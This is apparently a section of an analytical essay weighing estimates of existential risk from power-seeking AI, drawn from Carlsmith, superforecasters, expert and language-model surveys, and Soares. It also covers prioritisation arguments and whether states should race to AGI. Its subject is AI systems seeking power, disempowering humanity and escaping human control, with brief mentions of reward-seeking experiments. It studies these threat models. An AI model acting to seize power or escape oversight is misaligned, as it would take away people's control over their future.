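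### Where the superforecasters disagree

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, about the same premises. They answered alone, then questioned one another's views, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares their median answers with his own. The last column of this table shows what his 5.1 per cent would become if he adopted their answer for that row's premise alone.

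| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's total with their figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable systems are possible | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology. Combining their answers to the first three premises with his answers to the last three gives about a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe. They were far more optimistic about what would happen next, and the disempowerment premise makes the largest difference. So they and Carlsmith disagree more about whether people would contain alignment failures than about whether alignment is hard.

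The gap on the sixth premise is different because Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which a good forecasting record carries little weight. Anyone who counts permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe by definition can ignore the premise, and the superforecasters' medians for the other five then multiply to 0.5 per cent.

Their medians for all six premises multiply to 0.2 per cent, yet they put the overall risk at 1 per cent. The two figures need not agree, because the median of several people's products usually differs from the product of their medians. Still, a fivefold gap suggests that how an estimate is assembled matters a good deal. They also gave a 6 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070.

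Carlsmith moved his estimate only a little towards theirs. Their written arguments had mostly not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust forecasting skill on questions about the distant future. It seems right that he still treated their lower numbers as some evidence against his own view.

### Surveys of researchers, experts and language models

The most familiar figure comes from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures. The mean is the better summary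 for someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

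| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. Their agreement supports the argument about verification, although it is a judgement and not a measurement. The question also differs from the one about extinction, because a disaster that killed a billion people would count even if the rest recovered, while a permanent takeover that killed no one would not.

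Other estimates vary widely. The revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent on average, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Toby Ord's 2020 estimate was one in six, with AI accounting for about ten percentage points. Among computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99 per cent and Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

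*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a November 2026 study, reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Human researchers' answers had ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The similarity of the models' answers is weak evidence, though, because the models learned from much the same text and probably absorbed the same published estimates.

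Estimates of the risk depend on who answers as well as on what they know. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk in 2026 gave a median estimate between 40 and 60 per cent before the event, but people worried about extinction are more likely to attend one. Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it. Selection can also lower estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Some of their low estimates may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the argument rather than a considered rejection of it.

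Nobody can settle these differences by checking the forecasters' records. We can test a weather forecaster's "10 per cent" by counting how often it rains on the days they say it, but we have no set of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence. The best substitute is accuracy on nearer questions. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament on existential risks, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well, so their records give no reason to prefer either group's view of 2100.

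### Whether multiplying premises gives the right answer

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares argues that Carlsmith's method pushes the estimate down because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near one half. Multiplying n such probabilities gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 per cent for three steps and about 1.6 per cent for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

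Soares is also concerned that people forget to update as they go along. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will respond badly to dangerous AI. If they respond badly, high-impact failures and disempowerment each have a 90 per cent chance. If they respond well, each has a 10 per cent chance. Taken separately, each has a 50 per cent chance, so careless multiplication gives 25 per cent for both. The true figure is

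0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

Multiplying the probabilities works if each one takes the earlier premises into account. The chance of high-impact failures is 50 per cent. Once they have occurred, the chance of disempowerment is 82 per cent, because the failures are evidence that institutions are responding badly. The chance of both is therefore 0.50 × 0.82, or 41 per cent. But it is hard to settle on 82 per cent when the disempowerment premise, considered on its own, seems only about 50 per cent likely.

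Soares gave quick estimates of 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to about 69 per cent. He got 77 per cent from a three-premise version of the argument. The extra steps evidently lowered his answer too, but by far less than the gap between his answer and Carlsmith's. Most of that gap comes from their different beliefs about alignment and human competence.

Carlsmith replies that some claims do depend on many things going a certain way. For example, the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny, and estimating it in one step would be a mistake. His three-premise version also came to about 5 per cent, but this is not an independent check because he tried to keep its figures consistent with the longer version.

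A pessimist can apply the same method to survival by listing what it requires. In an example from Soares, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a competent research community. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith objects that people might survive without all three, for instance if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. The objection is fair, but some requirements for survival must all be met. If 20 developers each have a 98 per cent chance of never releasing a catastrophic system, and their chances are independent, the chance that none of them releases one is about 67 per cent.

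Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk from the chance that each of their four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If that chance is 50 per cent for each story, the risk is 6.25 per cent. At 10 per cent each, the risk is one in 10,000, and at 90 per cent each, it is about 66 per cent. They argue that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance that extremely powerful AI never arrives is at most 80 per cent must be at least 75 per cent confident in alignment or oversight to put the risk below 5 per cent.

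This is a good test of an optimist's consistency, but Soares's complaint applies here too, because a person who is unsure about all four stories ends up near one in 16. None of these methods can turn uncertainty about the premises into a precise estimate of risk. They are more useful for finding where people disagree, as they were with the superforecasters.

### How high a probability is high enough

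There is no single probability above which a risk deserves priority. Roughly speaking, a precaution is worth taking if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe, L is what the catastrophe would destroy and C is what the precaution costs. The total risk does not appear in the formula. A person who puts the risk at 50 per cent but thinks nothing can reduce it has less reason to spend money than one who puts it at 1 per cent and thinks half of that avoidable.

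The case for priority is that L is enormous. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, cutting its probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives on average. Someone can find that important without caring about distant generations. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, would also count everyone who might have lived later, which makes L even larger.

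The case for treating misaligned AI as an existential threat is stronger because the loss of human control would be irreversible. People usually make technologies safer by learning from accidents, but after an accident that ended human control, they would have no chance to apply the lessons. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which governments prepare for without first showing that the worst outcome is likely. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because smaller AI failures may give people several chances to learn before one that ends human control. The superforecasters seem to have expected something like this.

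*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how large a risk a well-meaning planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. Suppose advanced AI would either double the value of the future or destroy it. A planner who cared only about the expected total would accept any risk p below 50 per cent, because 2(1 − p) would then be more than 1. This result assumes that the choice is now or never. If people could have the same benefits ten years later at a lower risk, going ahead now would gain them only ten years of benefits. In a future lasting 1,000 years, that is 1 per cent of the total, so lowering the risk by about one percentage point would justify the wait. For someone who counts only the next 40 years, it is a quarter of the total, so waiting would have to reduce the risk by much more.

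### Objections to giving it priority

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that unprecedented concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. As examples of that concern, he cites an international summit called by the British prime minister in 2023, more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute, and a California bill aimed largely at existential risks from AI. He thinks the argument from power-seeking is too weak to justify this concern. If the risk is lower than longtermists suppose, spending on poverty, global health and climate change becomes relatively more worthwhile.

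Defenders can reply that a weak argument for a high probability doesn't show that the probability is very low, and that even a 1 per cent risk would justify a great deal of effort if the effort worked. But this reply is not enough on its own. If it were, anyone could claim priority over malaria prevention by describing a big enough disaster that nobody can rule out. Defenders also need some evidence that the danger is real and that the proposed work would reduce it. The experiments on reward-seeking and the incidents at OpenAI are some evidence of danger, but they fall far short of showing a 1 per cent risk of extinction. There is even less evidence that particular safety measures would lower the risk.

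Another objection is that worrying about extinction draws money and attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022, and panellists expected deepfakes and automated targeting to increase them further. Some measures help with both problems. Better computer security, for example, protects the public from fraud and makes it harder for a misaligned system to spread. The objection is more serious for work that does compete for funds, such as research on how to oversee systems that do not exist yet.

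Safety measures could also concentrate power. To enforce a limit on training, a government would have to know who owns large numbers of chips and what they do with them. It could use the same powers to favour friendly companies or punish critics, and strict licensing would protect large developers from new competitors. The danger is plausible. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

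Those who favour limits can answer that leaving AI unregulated would also concentrate power, in whichever companies or governments win. The panel's forecast partly supports them, because it attributes the concentration to rapid AI progress, not regulation. This argument supports narrow rules with expiry dates and independent courts better than it supports giving one agency permanent control over computing.

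### Whether a state should race its rivals

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have estimated the risk of catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25 per cent in interviews, yet their companies continue to develop AI. A common justification is that someone worse would otherwise develop advanced AI first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a state's own interest even if it has good reason to fear its rivals. For much of the argument they grant what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else. Supporters see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. These are the payoffs to one state:

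| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely for the winner too. This alone changes little, since racing against a rival that races is still better than holding back, which yields 0. The change matters more if a state can influence its rival. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the state does, but will hold back with probability q if the state holds back. Mutual restraint yields 3, so restraint is worth 3q on average, while racing is worth 1. Restraint is then better if q is above one third. With the original payoff of 2, q would have to be above two thirds. The numbers are only illustrative, but the more dangerous a joint race is, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will reciprocate restraint.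 If a joint race were worse than defeat, as it might be if it led to extinction, restraint would be better even against a rival certain to race.

They give several reasons to expect a race to go badly. A race would leave less time for safety research at each level of capability. Even if alignment were solved, there would still be risks of misuse, a gradual transfer of power to machines and a preventive war by the losing side. AI that could locate hidden submarines and missiles would also weaken nuclear deterrence, because a country that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack would have more reason to use them early.

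Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning an AI race would be as valuable as supporters of racing think. A small lead might not be enough to dominate anyone, and a large one would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal the leading model, since AI companies cannot currently keep out the most capable state hackers, or they could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

The argument is persuasive against racing by default. It is weaker when a state has strong evidence that its rival will not stop, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what the state should do then. Cooperation would also require a way to check that the other side was complying. Chips and data centres are easier to monitor than ideas, but a government that hid one large training run could gain a great deal.

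Most of these positions can be found in American politics in 2026. The government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. But on 12 June 2026 the government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amodei's proposed freeze after each breakthrough model suits someone who thinks the danger is serious but does not want to fall far behind a rival. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want training to stop altogether, which makes sense if they think the risk is much higher or expect other countries to stop too. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 has little reason to support either measure on these grounds, though they might still want rules against fraud and hacking.
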